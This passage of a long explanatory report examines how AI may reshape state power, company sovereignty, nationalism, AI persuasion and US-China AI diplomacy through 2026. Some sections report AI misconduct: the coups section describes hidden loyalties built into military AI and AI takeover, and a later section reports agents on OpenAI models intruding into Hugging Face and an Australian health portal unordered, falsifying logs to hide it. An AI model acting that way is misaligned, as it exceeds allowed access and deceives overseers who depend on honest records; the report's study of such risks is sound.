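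*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI to score countries' histories in these terms. It places Britain and the United States inside the corridor and Congo near the bottom for both state and society. In its scores, China leaves the corridor for despotism after 1949, as does Iran after 1979. The scores illustrate the idea but aren't reliable measurements. For instance, the account of Congo places Mobutu's rule before independence in 1960, but he seized power in 1965.

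Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. The state could become too powerful by automating decisions that officials now make at their own discretion. An official may bend a cruel rule for a family in trouble, or quietly fail to enforce it. An AI system could apply the rule to everyone, which would make the state more efficient but remove one of the checks on its leaders. The state could also become too weak, because companies and private groups might adopt AGI so much faster than governments that people stopped seeing the state as legitimate or useful.

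Better technology doesn't automatically make a state more capable. Bullock and colleagues mention a trial in which a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. The tax department still acted on these findings slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for doing so.

Samuel Hammond, one of the three, had already described the weak state in more detail in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays. He starts from transaction costs, the effort of finding partners, making deals and checking that others keep them. Governments provide many services because private bargaining over them would take too much effort. AI could make this bargaining easy, so private companies could take over some of these services.

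Cheaper monitoring can also make a state larger. Hammond cites research that found the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraphs let politicians monitor distant officials. But he expects AI to weaken liberal governments, because their constitutions limit how they can use it. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, an American court still couldn't force a defendant to take the test, while an employer could secretly analyse a worker's face. China's government has no such limits, and Hammond expects it to tighten its control.

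In a later essay in the series, which the Foundation for American Innovation published in September 2023, Hammond imagines where this might lead. By the early 2030s, AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and people turn to private AI judges. Neighbourhoods then buy their own drones and face-recognition cameras. After 2040, many cities become company towns, and the American armed forces concentrate on threats at home. Some countries are police states, some have collapsed, and others are open societies with capable digital governments. Strong states conquer their failed neighbours, and new sovereignty movements spring up inside the United States. War and nationalism therefore continue in this scenario, even as some states decline.

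Hammond's forecast assumes that the American government hardly changes for two decades, but his example of New York taxis suggests that governments adapt faster. He describes as a small change of regime the five years in which taxis fell from about 90% of trips to about 10% as Uber and similar apps took over. New York's taxi commission later licensed the apps' drivers, limited the number of their cars and set minimum pay. Hammond sees an alternative in Estonia, whose government offers its services through software that other programs can connect to, and he discusses it as a model for governing with AGI in a later interview with Forethought.

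### Do companies outrank states?

Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2021 that the largest technology companies had become powers in their own right. He called the emerging order “technopolar” because states no longer held all the power. After the attack on the United States Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, and Apple, Google and Amazon cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters. The companies acted before any court or legislature did. Bremmer thought they exercised a kind of sovereignty over digital space, where they wrote the rules and governments struggled to follow what was happening.

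Susan Strange, a scholar of the world economy, had already written in *The Retreat of the State* that markets had become the masters of governments on many crucial issues. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) quotes her, but also cites Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who show how states can turn companies into tools of national power. For example, most of the world's internet traffic passed through American companies, and the US government used this to spy on other countries. On this view, governments leave powerful companies alone because governments benefit from them.

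A company that wanted to rule without a state's permission would need several things that governments largely control.

| | What companies have | What governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The designs and the factories | Restrict exports, seize stock, subsidize rivals |
| Electricity | Contracts and some power stations of their own | Refuse permits or cut the supply |
| Law | Lawyers, lobbyists and the option of moving some work abroad | Tax, license, break up or nationalize a company |
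| Force | Guards and skilled programmers | Send police, soldiers or intelligence services |

Few countries design or make advanced chips, so a few governments have a great deal of power over AI and most have very little. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) notes that even the European Union relies on American cloud providers. A country that runs its hospitals and tax office on American cloud services could be helpless if the provider withdrew. Its government would have lost power, but much of that power would have gone to the US government, which can give the provider orders.

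*Algorithmic A-Legality* describes a harder case, in which AI agents run on computers scattered across many countries and pay for them with their own digital money. Such agents are hard to govern by law because courts can't fine or imprison them. But they run on machines that somebody owns, and courts already hold people responsible for harm caused by things that can't be punished, such as dogs and faulty boilers. The article's more practical point is that companies cross borders easily, while each country relies on small, underfunded agencies to enforce its rules.

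The American government probably has enough legal authority to take over AGI as a military technology, according to *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, a LessWrong post. But officials might not use that authority in time. The right to cancel an AI company's contract is of little use if cancelling would shut down the army's logistics and pension payments. A government is much safer with several competing suppliers, or with a working copy of the model that its own staff can run.

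The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed in early 2026, partly over whether a private company can demand red lines in a national security contract. In an interview that the Hoover Institution (2026) shared that March, the policy analyst Dean Ball discusses this question, along with autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A company can refuse to sell without red lines, but it can't stop the Pentagon from buying from a competitor. Its refusal would be far more powerful if no competitor had anything nearly as good. These limits could also protect citizens from their own government, though a company that nobody elected would be choosing what they are.

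Companies depend on people as well. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. AI researchers had this influence because they were scarce and hard to replace. Reis sees signs that resistance to military work has weakened since. If AI systems took over AI research, company heads would have little need for human researchers, just as governments would have little need for human soldiers if AI systems replaced them.

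### Coups and AI takeover

Anyone who has seized a country by force has needed many people to help or at least stand aside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this need. A head of state might order military AI systems to obey him personally, or developers might secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that the army later bought. A small group could also keep the most powerful AI to itself and use it for planning and hacking. The paper recommends that outsiders check AI systems for hidden loyalties, that military systems refuse illegal orders, and that no single person control the best models. If such a group took over a state that was far ahead in AI, it could decide whether to fight, make peace or encourage national pride, and its own citizens and foreign governments might be unable to stop it.

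AI systems might also take power for themselves. That would make the choice irrelevant, because no government would have the authority to start a war or the freedom to give up its sovereignty. This outcome is much more contested. AI systems would have to pursue aims that their makers didn't intend and become capable enough to defeat attempts to stop them, all before people noticed the danger and responded. Rendall and colleagues call any analysis of an AI race that ignores this risk “drastically incomplete”. They also name critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that AI can improve itself as quickly as that idea assumes. If he is right, a sudden takeover is less likely, but the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe is still possible. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists both a takeover by misaligned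 AI and “not much” as possible results of building AGI.

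## Would AI weaken or strengthen national loyalty?

Citizens could stay patriotic even if their government lost much of its power. Very few researchers have directly studied how AI affects national loyalty. Theories of how nationalism arose suggest what might happen if AI removed its causes, and studies of earlier technologies provide some evidence.

### Schools, print and armies

In his 1983 book *Nations and Nationalism*, Gellner traced nationalism to the needs of industry. An industrial economy keeps growing, so jobs keep changing and few people spend their lives doing what their parents did. Workers have to retrain and communicate clearly with strangers, so they need a general education first, which Gellner compared to the basic training army recruits receive before they learn a speciality. No family or village can provide it, and only a state can pay for it and maintain its standards.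 People's careers and self-respect then depend on the culture they went to school in, so they want a state that protects it.

Farming societies had no such need. As Gellner explained in *Culture in Agrarian Society* (1983), an extract from the book, rulers wanted taxes and peace from their peasants and had no interest in giving them a common culture. The ruling class of Tunisia in the early 19th century considered itself Turkish but couldn't speak the language.

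If AI did nearly all the work, economic growth would no longer depend on people who could retrain, so states would lose their economic reason for schooling everyone in one culture. This follows from Gellner's theory, but he died in 1995 and didn't draw the conclusion. He came closest when he imagined a rich society that had stopped changing, like the one in *Brave New World*, and wrote that the social basis of nationalism would then be very different.

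The same theory suggests that AI could strengthen nationalism before that point. While AI changes jobs without abolishing them, people will have to retrain more often and depend more on national schools. Gellner also thought nationalism was most violent early in industrialization, when some groups grew rich before others and the poor could tell the rich apart by their language or culture. If AI enriched one ethnic group in a country and left another without work, it could recreate those conditions.

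Gellner's critics think he misses the emotion in nationalism by treating love of country as a by-product of the labour market, a complaint he restates in *Ernest Gellner Replies to Critics* (1997). If they are right, national loyalty could outlast the jobs that he thought produced it. The Greeks rebelled against the Ottoman Empire in 1821, when they had hardly any industry, which also suggests that nationalism has other causes.

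Benedict Anderson's *Imagined Communities* (1983) emphasizes the role of print in creating national loyalty. Printers could sell more books in everyday languages than in Latin. Speakers of different dialects learned to read the same standard language and began to feel they belonged with readers they would never meet. Instant AI translation could let Poles and Koreans read the same news and argue about it. It could also let speakers of Welsh or Kurdish work without using the majority's language, which might help smaller nations break away. Both possibilities are inferences from Anderson's theory, not his own claims.

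Anderson's own account of Latin America is a reason to doubt that translation would merge nations. Spain's colonies on the American mainland shared a written language but became more than a dozen separate countries. Personalized news could even divide existing nations. If a chatbot gave each citizen a different version of events, they would have less in common with one another but be no closer to foreigners.

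Charles Tilly argued that war built Europe's states by making rulers depend on taxpayers and soldiers. One can infer from this that a government with an unmanned army has less reason to teach patriotism, because it needs fewer people willing to die for their country.

Mass armies began to shrink well before modern AI. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways made mass armies possible in the 19th century and that precision weapons made them less useful in the late 20th. Patriotism can evidently survive for a generation without conscription. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and 30 years later 70% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they were extremely proud of their nationality. Drones have not replaced soldiers so far. Ukraine uses drones on an enormous scale, but in 2024 it lowered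 the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25.

### Earlier forecasts

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that trade and finance had made conquest unprofitable, since a country that plundered its neighbour would ruin its own banks and customers. He thought war was futile and hoped governments would realize this, though people often remember him as having said it was impossible. The First World War began four years later and was as ruinous as he had warned, but that did little to weaken national loyalty at the start. Europe's socialist parties had promised to oppose a war between workers of different countries, but in August 1914 the largest of them, the German party, voted to fund the war.

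In *The End of the Nation State* (1995), the Japanese management consultant Kenichi Ohmae predicted that borders would no longer constrain investment, industry, information technology and consumers. He also expected economic regions, such as northern Italy, or Hong Kong together with neighbouring parts of China, to matter more than countries. The United Nations has since grown from 185 members to 193. In 2020, Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong that sharply restricted political freedom there.

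John Perry Barlow, an American songwriter and internet activist, told the world's governments in his 1996 declaration of cyberspace independence that they had no sovereignty online. China later built a system that blocks foreign websites, and the European Union made foreign companies follow its privacy rules. In 2024, the campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries. The anthropologist Thomas Hylland Eriksen argued in 2007 that the internet often strengthened national identity because it kept emigrants in touch with their homelands.

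All three men saw real changes in how people traded or communicated. Their record is a good reason to doubt that translation software or online friendships will dissolve nations. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because none of the technologies they discussed made workers and soldiers unnecessary.

### Sovereign AI and national rivalry

Many governments already treat AI as a national project. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet on AI Nationalism* (2024) describes AI sovereignty as a nation developing AI "for its people, by its people and within its borders". E-International Relations' *AI Nationalism and the Multipolar Future* counts embedding national values in code as part of AI nationalism.

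Singh and Sengupta count alignment with local languages and values as part of sovereign AI, along with control of data, computing and models. Only the alignment has much to do with national feeling. A country could own all its data centres and still run a model that learned its values from foreign texts. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN is developing models in Arabic, and India is spending about $1.1 billion on a programme that combines public computing infrastructure with multilingual tools.

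India shows how sovereign AI could work differently from the national schooling that Gellner described. Its translation service, Bhashini, is meant to give people public services in their own languages, so India no longer has to teach everyone the same language. This could make minorities feel more at home in the country. It could also strengthen their attachment to their own state or region, especially since, as Singh and Sengupta point out, state governments and regional institutions often decide cultural questions.

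Rivalry can strengthen national feeling more directly. Kerry McInerney, a Cambridge researcher, examines how talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China revives older nationalist projects. *AI Sovereignty* presents a model in which an adversary's progress can lead a government to put more workers, water and electricity into AI. The model is untested and doesn't include public opinion, but a government that wanted citizens to accept higher electricity bills would probably appeal to their patriotism.

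An actual attack would be a much stronger appeal to national loyalty. The share of Americans who told Gallup they were extremely proud of their nationality rose from 55% in January 2001 to 65% in June 2002, after the September 11 attacks. It had fallen to 41% by 2025, so the effect didn't last. A long AI race with no attack might produce less unity than either government hoped for.

### Job losses and nationalist voting

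Workers who lose their jobs to machines may turn to nationalist parties, even though foreigners didn't build or buy most of the machines. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared American local labour markets in the 2016 presidential election and found that Donald Trump gained more support where industrial robots had spread more. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if robot use hadn't grown in the preceding years.

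Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point, and by fewer than 80,000 votes altogether, so a small effect was enough to change the result. A comparison of places can't show whether the people whose jobs were at risk were the ones who changed their votes.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individual voters in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. They estimated the job each person would probably have had before robots spread, rather than using the person's current job, because someone now working in a shop might have lost a factory job to a robot. To measure exposure, they combined this estimate with how easily machines could do that work and how fast the country was adopting robots. People who were more exposed were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, traditional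 values and globalization.

Colantone and Stanig's earlier work on Chinese imports in 15 western European countries from 1988 to 2007 gives a sense of how large such effects can be. A region whose exposure to these imports was one standard deviation higher gave the radical right a little under two percentage points more of the vote. That was a large relative increase, since these parties averaged only about 5% at the time, but it did not change how most people voted.

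Nicole Wu's analysis of a 2016 American election survey suggests why automation might help nationalists. Workers in jobs that machines could easily do were more likely to oppose free trade and want less immigration. She thinks they blame foreigners for changes that technology caused. Politicians who promise to keep out foreign goods and workers can then appeal to these voters, and few politicians promise to restrict software instead.

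New technology also benefits some workers. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 and found that workplace computers benefited those with a moderate or high level of education. These workers became more likely to vote, and to support the Conservatives when they were in government, which the researchers interpret as satisfaction with the status quo. AI threatens many of the office jobs they hold. If these workers lost out to AI, nationalist parties might gain voters they have rarely reached. But well-educated workers might instead blame AI companies and vote for parties that promised to tax those companies.

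### Persuasion by AI

Governments could also use AI to persuade their citizens to be more loyal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that tested how persuasive AI is. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human experts were debaters who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, and the most persuasive won up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group.

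| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI also won over 48% of the people who initially opposed the proposal, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

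The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote almost 300 words per reply, nearly instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. This would help a government that wanted to spread national myths.

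In a follow-up five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

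If a government persuaded a tenth of its citizens to have one such conversation, and their opinions shifted by a lasting 1.9 points, the national average would move by only about 0.2 points. A chatbot that people used every day at school and work might have much more influence, but the experiments didn't test that. They also measured opinions on particular policies, and a person's attachment to a country is probably harder to change. Separatists and foreign governments could use the same technology to weaken loyalty to the state.

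Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the best models could decide which positions those models argue for. A government whose citizens rely on foreign chatbots therefore has a political reason to want its own models, in addition to the economic and military reasons.

### Shared danger, abundance and online communities

The most familiar argument that AI will weaken nationalism is that AI endangers everyone, and Current Affairs calls for international cooperation for this reason. Scientists who called for a world government after 1945 made the same argument about the atomic bomb. The Covid-19 pandemic tested the argument by threatening every country at once. Scientists shared data across borders, but governments still put their own citizens first when supplies were short. By late April 2020, according to the World Trade Organization, 80 countries and customs territories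 had restricted exports, mostly of medical supplies such as masks.

Abundance might weaken nationalism by leaving people less to compete for, but much would depend on who handed out the wealth. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that American counties that received more government relief in the 1930s bought more war bonds and produced more volunteers in the Second World War. If national governments paid every citizen an income from AI, people might become more loyal to them. Citizenship would also be worth more, which would give citizens a reason to exclude others. In Qatar, where citizens share in the country's gas wealth, only about one resident in ten is a citizen. Payments from a global fund or a private company might instead weaken national loyalty, but both possibilities are guesses.

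People might also become more attached to online communities or to AI systems themselves. In a 2025 survey by the charity Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion, and about half used one regularly. But a teenager can confide in a chatbot and still feel loyal to their country. In 2022, the investor Balaji Srinivasan proposed that online communities buy land around the world and seek diplomatic recognition as "network states". Their members would still need passports, courts and protection from existing governments. If such communities won recognition, they might become new nations that demand loyalty from their members.

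### What people tell pollsters

Recent surveys show no general decline in national identity. In 2023, the Pew Research Center asked people in 23 countries what makes someone truly belong to their nation. In the median country, 91% considered it important to speak the most common language, and 81% to share the country's customs and traditions. If people keep thinking this way, they may still see someone who relies on a translation app as a foreigner.

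National pride can fall for reasons unrelated to technology. In 2025, 58% of Americans told Gallup they were extremely or very proud of their nationality, the lowest share since the company began asking in 2001. The share was 92% among Republicans and 36% among Democrats, which suggests that the decline had more to do with who was president than with AI.

People can also belong to something larger without giving up the nation. In the European Union's spring 2025 survey, 75% of respondents said they felt they were citizens of the Union, the highest share in more than two decades. In earlier rounds, about nine in ten said they felt attached to their own country, so most people who feel they are EU citizens must also feel attached to their country.

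International rules on AI are popular. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About three-quarters wanted international laws to govern AI, slightly more than wanted their national governments to regulate it. Respondents didn't have to choose between safety and an advantage for their own country, so their support might weaken if a treaty seemed to help a rival.

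In the median country of Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 55% trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively and 53% trusted the European Union, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% China. Voters would probably be more willing to support a treaty that let countries check one another than one that left either of the two leading AI powers in charge.

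## What have governments done so far?

By late 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither had accepted a limit on the AI it could build, and Washington had just made it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips.

### The September agreement

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their main agreement on AI came in Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026) quotes the terms from a White House fact sheet. The two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and open a channel for communicating about incidents. They would also say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because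 Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, so in American statements the term also covers ordinary AI.

The Chinese account has a different emphasis. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi proposed continuing the AI dialogue that the two governments began in Geneva in 2024. He wanted them to prevent misuse together, keep AI under human control, and draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other. The last point looks like a polite objection to American export controls on chips.

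Xi didn't mention an incident channel in his published remarks. Beijing didn't immediately comment when the White House announced one, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, later confirmed that the leaders wanted to make good use of the AI dialogue, The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reported. Both governments therefore supported the talks, but the published details of the channel came from Washington.

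There were few such details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would tell the other. Just before the November meeting, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

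Experts interviewed by VOA, an American government broadcaster, suggested some answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. To warn the other about such incidents, each government would first have to make its own companies report them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel would be much less useful for deliberate attacks, because a government that ordered one would have a strong reason to call it an accident.

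Such an arrangement can succeed even if it starts out vague. The American and Soviet governments had a hotline for eight years before they promised, in 1971, to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. But governments may have less time than that to work out the details for AI.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

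Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and again insisted on human control. It doesn't mention the incident channel or any exchange of testing methods. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured some minimum guardrails but hadn't defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The White House had not published its own account by the next day.

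Bessent then said more specifically that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, which he called a major achievement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in “any military decisions” that AI makes, but later said that neither side should launch a “major military operation” without a human. The second version would allow a general to approve a bombing campaign and let AI choose thousands of targets.

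| Date | What the leaders reportedly agreed | Who made it public | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | How either side could check |
| September 2026 | Each side will warn the other about AI incidents | The White House | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| November 2026 | AI needs minimum guardrails | Trump, in an interview | What the guardrails are |
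| November 2026 | Humans will be involved in major military action | Bessent, in an interview | What "major" and "involved" mean |

The nuclear statement is the firmest of these, although President Biden made it with Xi two months before leaving office. Neither government has publicly withdrawn it, but they have not turned it into a treaty or agreed on how to verify it, and it does not stop armies from using AI for advice. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia, whose Soviet predecessor built the "dead hand" system, has made no such pledge with the United States.

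These agreements are good evidence that both governments fear an accident, but weak evidence that they are willing to restrain AI itself, because neither country would have to cancel a weapon or a training run to keep any of them.

### The United Nations

The UN has gone further in creating institutions, but these have less influence over the two leading powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The panel is supposed to summarize the evidence each year without telling governments what to do. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it can't study the uses of AI most likely to start a war.

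The United States opposed the panel when the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was also wary of the September agreement with China. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes him warning that dialogue must not “drift toward global governance” and rejecting any “globalist scheme of control”. The United States has also asked the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, not to govern AI.

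China is more supportive of international bodies. In July 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal might reflect a real interest in shared rules, but a country that is behind in AI also gains from rules that slow the leader, and a host country can shape a new organization.

Unlike the panel, the Security Council can make decisions that bind states, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned the Council that AI could endanger everyone.

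### Chips

The United States introduced export controls to keep the most powerful AI hardware out of China, but it has repeatedly tightened and loosened them. In 2022 the Biden administration banned sales of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. In 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a wider set of limits on sales to most of the world. It also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20 at the calculations AI training requires.

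Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, however, the Commerce Department tightened export controls on advanced American chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres outside China. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule gives Washington a say in what data centres may contain in five countries that aren't rivals in the AI race.

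A scandal partly explains the timing. Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November over his relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. Beijing called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that secrets had leaked. But the affair exposed a disagreement within the administration over how hard to press China, and officials then moved to close gaps in the controls, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026).

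China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, one option was to restrict rare earth exports again, which would have wrecked the trade truce. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also about to expire. Each country can therefore deny the other something it needs.

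This part of the record looks most like a path to conflict. If China's leaders come to expect a complete cut-off, Copeland's argument about trade suggests that they will have less reason to stay patient. But a government that thought its survival depended on AI probably wouldn't sell its rival the second-best chips. In November, Trump even suggested selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better chips had replaced them. His policy seems aimed at keeping a lead and making money from it.

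### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Americans who oppose slowing down usually argue that China won't slow down either. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Before the September summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI “exactly where it is” and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

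In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh finds little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence, and thinks that American talk of a race could start one. Chinese policy has mostly focused on putting AI to use. The government's “AI Plus” plan of August 2025 sets targets that a country can meet without AGI. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields such as industry, health care and public administration.

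Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has made AGI his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the industry would eventually build superintelligence. Alibaba had promised to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years, though the largest American technology companies each spend more than that in a single year.

Chip purchases offer a more direct test, but the evidence is mixed. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. A government in a desperate race would presumably buy every chip it could get, while one preparing for a longer contest might accept slower progress now so that Washington couldn't cut it off later. But Chinese companies have tried to rent American chips abroad, which shows that they wanted more computing power than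 they had at home, whatever their government wanted.

Chris McGuire, a former American national security official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. If so, its leaders could suddenly decide to race. The evidence available in late 2026 indicates that China is competing hard in AI and that some of its companies want superintelligence, but that its government hasn't publicly organized the country around building it first. American politicians often make a broader claim than this evidence supports.

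Xi has called for human control of AI but has not publicly proposed a pause, and a country can develop AI as fast as possible while still intending to control it. Trump may therefore be right that neither leader wants a pause, even if they want different things from the technology.

### Military AI

The American and Chinese armed forces are both adopting AI quickly. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. China's military has officially been preparing for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare since at least 2019. These programmes could help either side fight over Taiwan, but they are poor evidence that either is planning a war there, since armed forces adopt most useful technologies.

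In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in Spain signed a non-binding declaration on using military AI responsibly. The United States and China both declined to sign. The promise Bessent described nine months later covers some of the same issues, but the two governments can interpret it without consulting anyone else.

### Intrusions across borders

Several AI systems broke into other people's computers in 2026 without anyone ordering them to. In July, during a safety exercise, almost 700 agents built on OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

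The Australian case crossed a border and involved a government, though a friendly one. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether an American company had lost control of its system or American intelligence was using the company as cover. An incident channel is supposed to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

Before the September summit, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. The intrusions probably helped persuade them, although neither government has said how much. The intrusions also led to domestic investigations, including one by US Senator Josh Hawley into the Hugging Face attack.

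The same attack shows how hard it would be to send a warning in time. It took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Until then, OpenAI could not have told the American government what had happened, and even a good hotline to Beijing would not have changed that. Models that anyone can download pose another problem. Bessent complains that people are using dangerous Chinese models in cyberattacks, but the Chinese developers may have no idea who is running them.

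### Companies ask for a slower pace

In September 2026, some of the people building advanced AI publicly asked for restraint. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that “Dario is right”, as the news agency ANI reported that month. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

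The companies can't easily do the rest by themselves. One that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others, and competitors who agreed to slow down together might break competition law. They need a government to permit or require a joint slowdown, which is evidence against the idea that technology companies already have more power than states. Today's leading companies could also benefit from such rules, since the expense of complying may keep smaller rivals out.

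The American government gave them something much weaker. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may still be useful if auditors find problems early, and a government that later wanted to make the rules compulsory could use it as a draft. But it includes no commitment to slow down. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

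### Talking like Cold War rivals

Little in this record points towards shared authority. The United States and China have agreed to exchange information, but neither has accepted inspections or given another body the power to block its actions. Even the first summit of the American, Chinese and Russian presidents, also held in Shenzhen, produced only a four-point declaration, and AI was not one of the points. According to the Romanian news report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, the declaration covered strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the UN.

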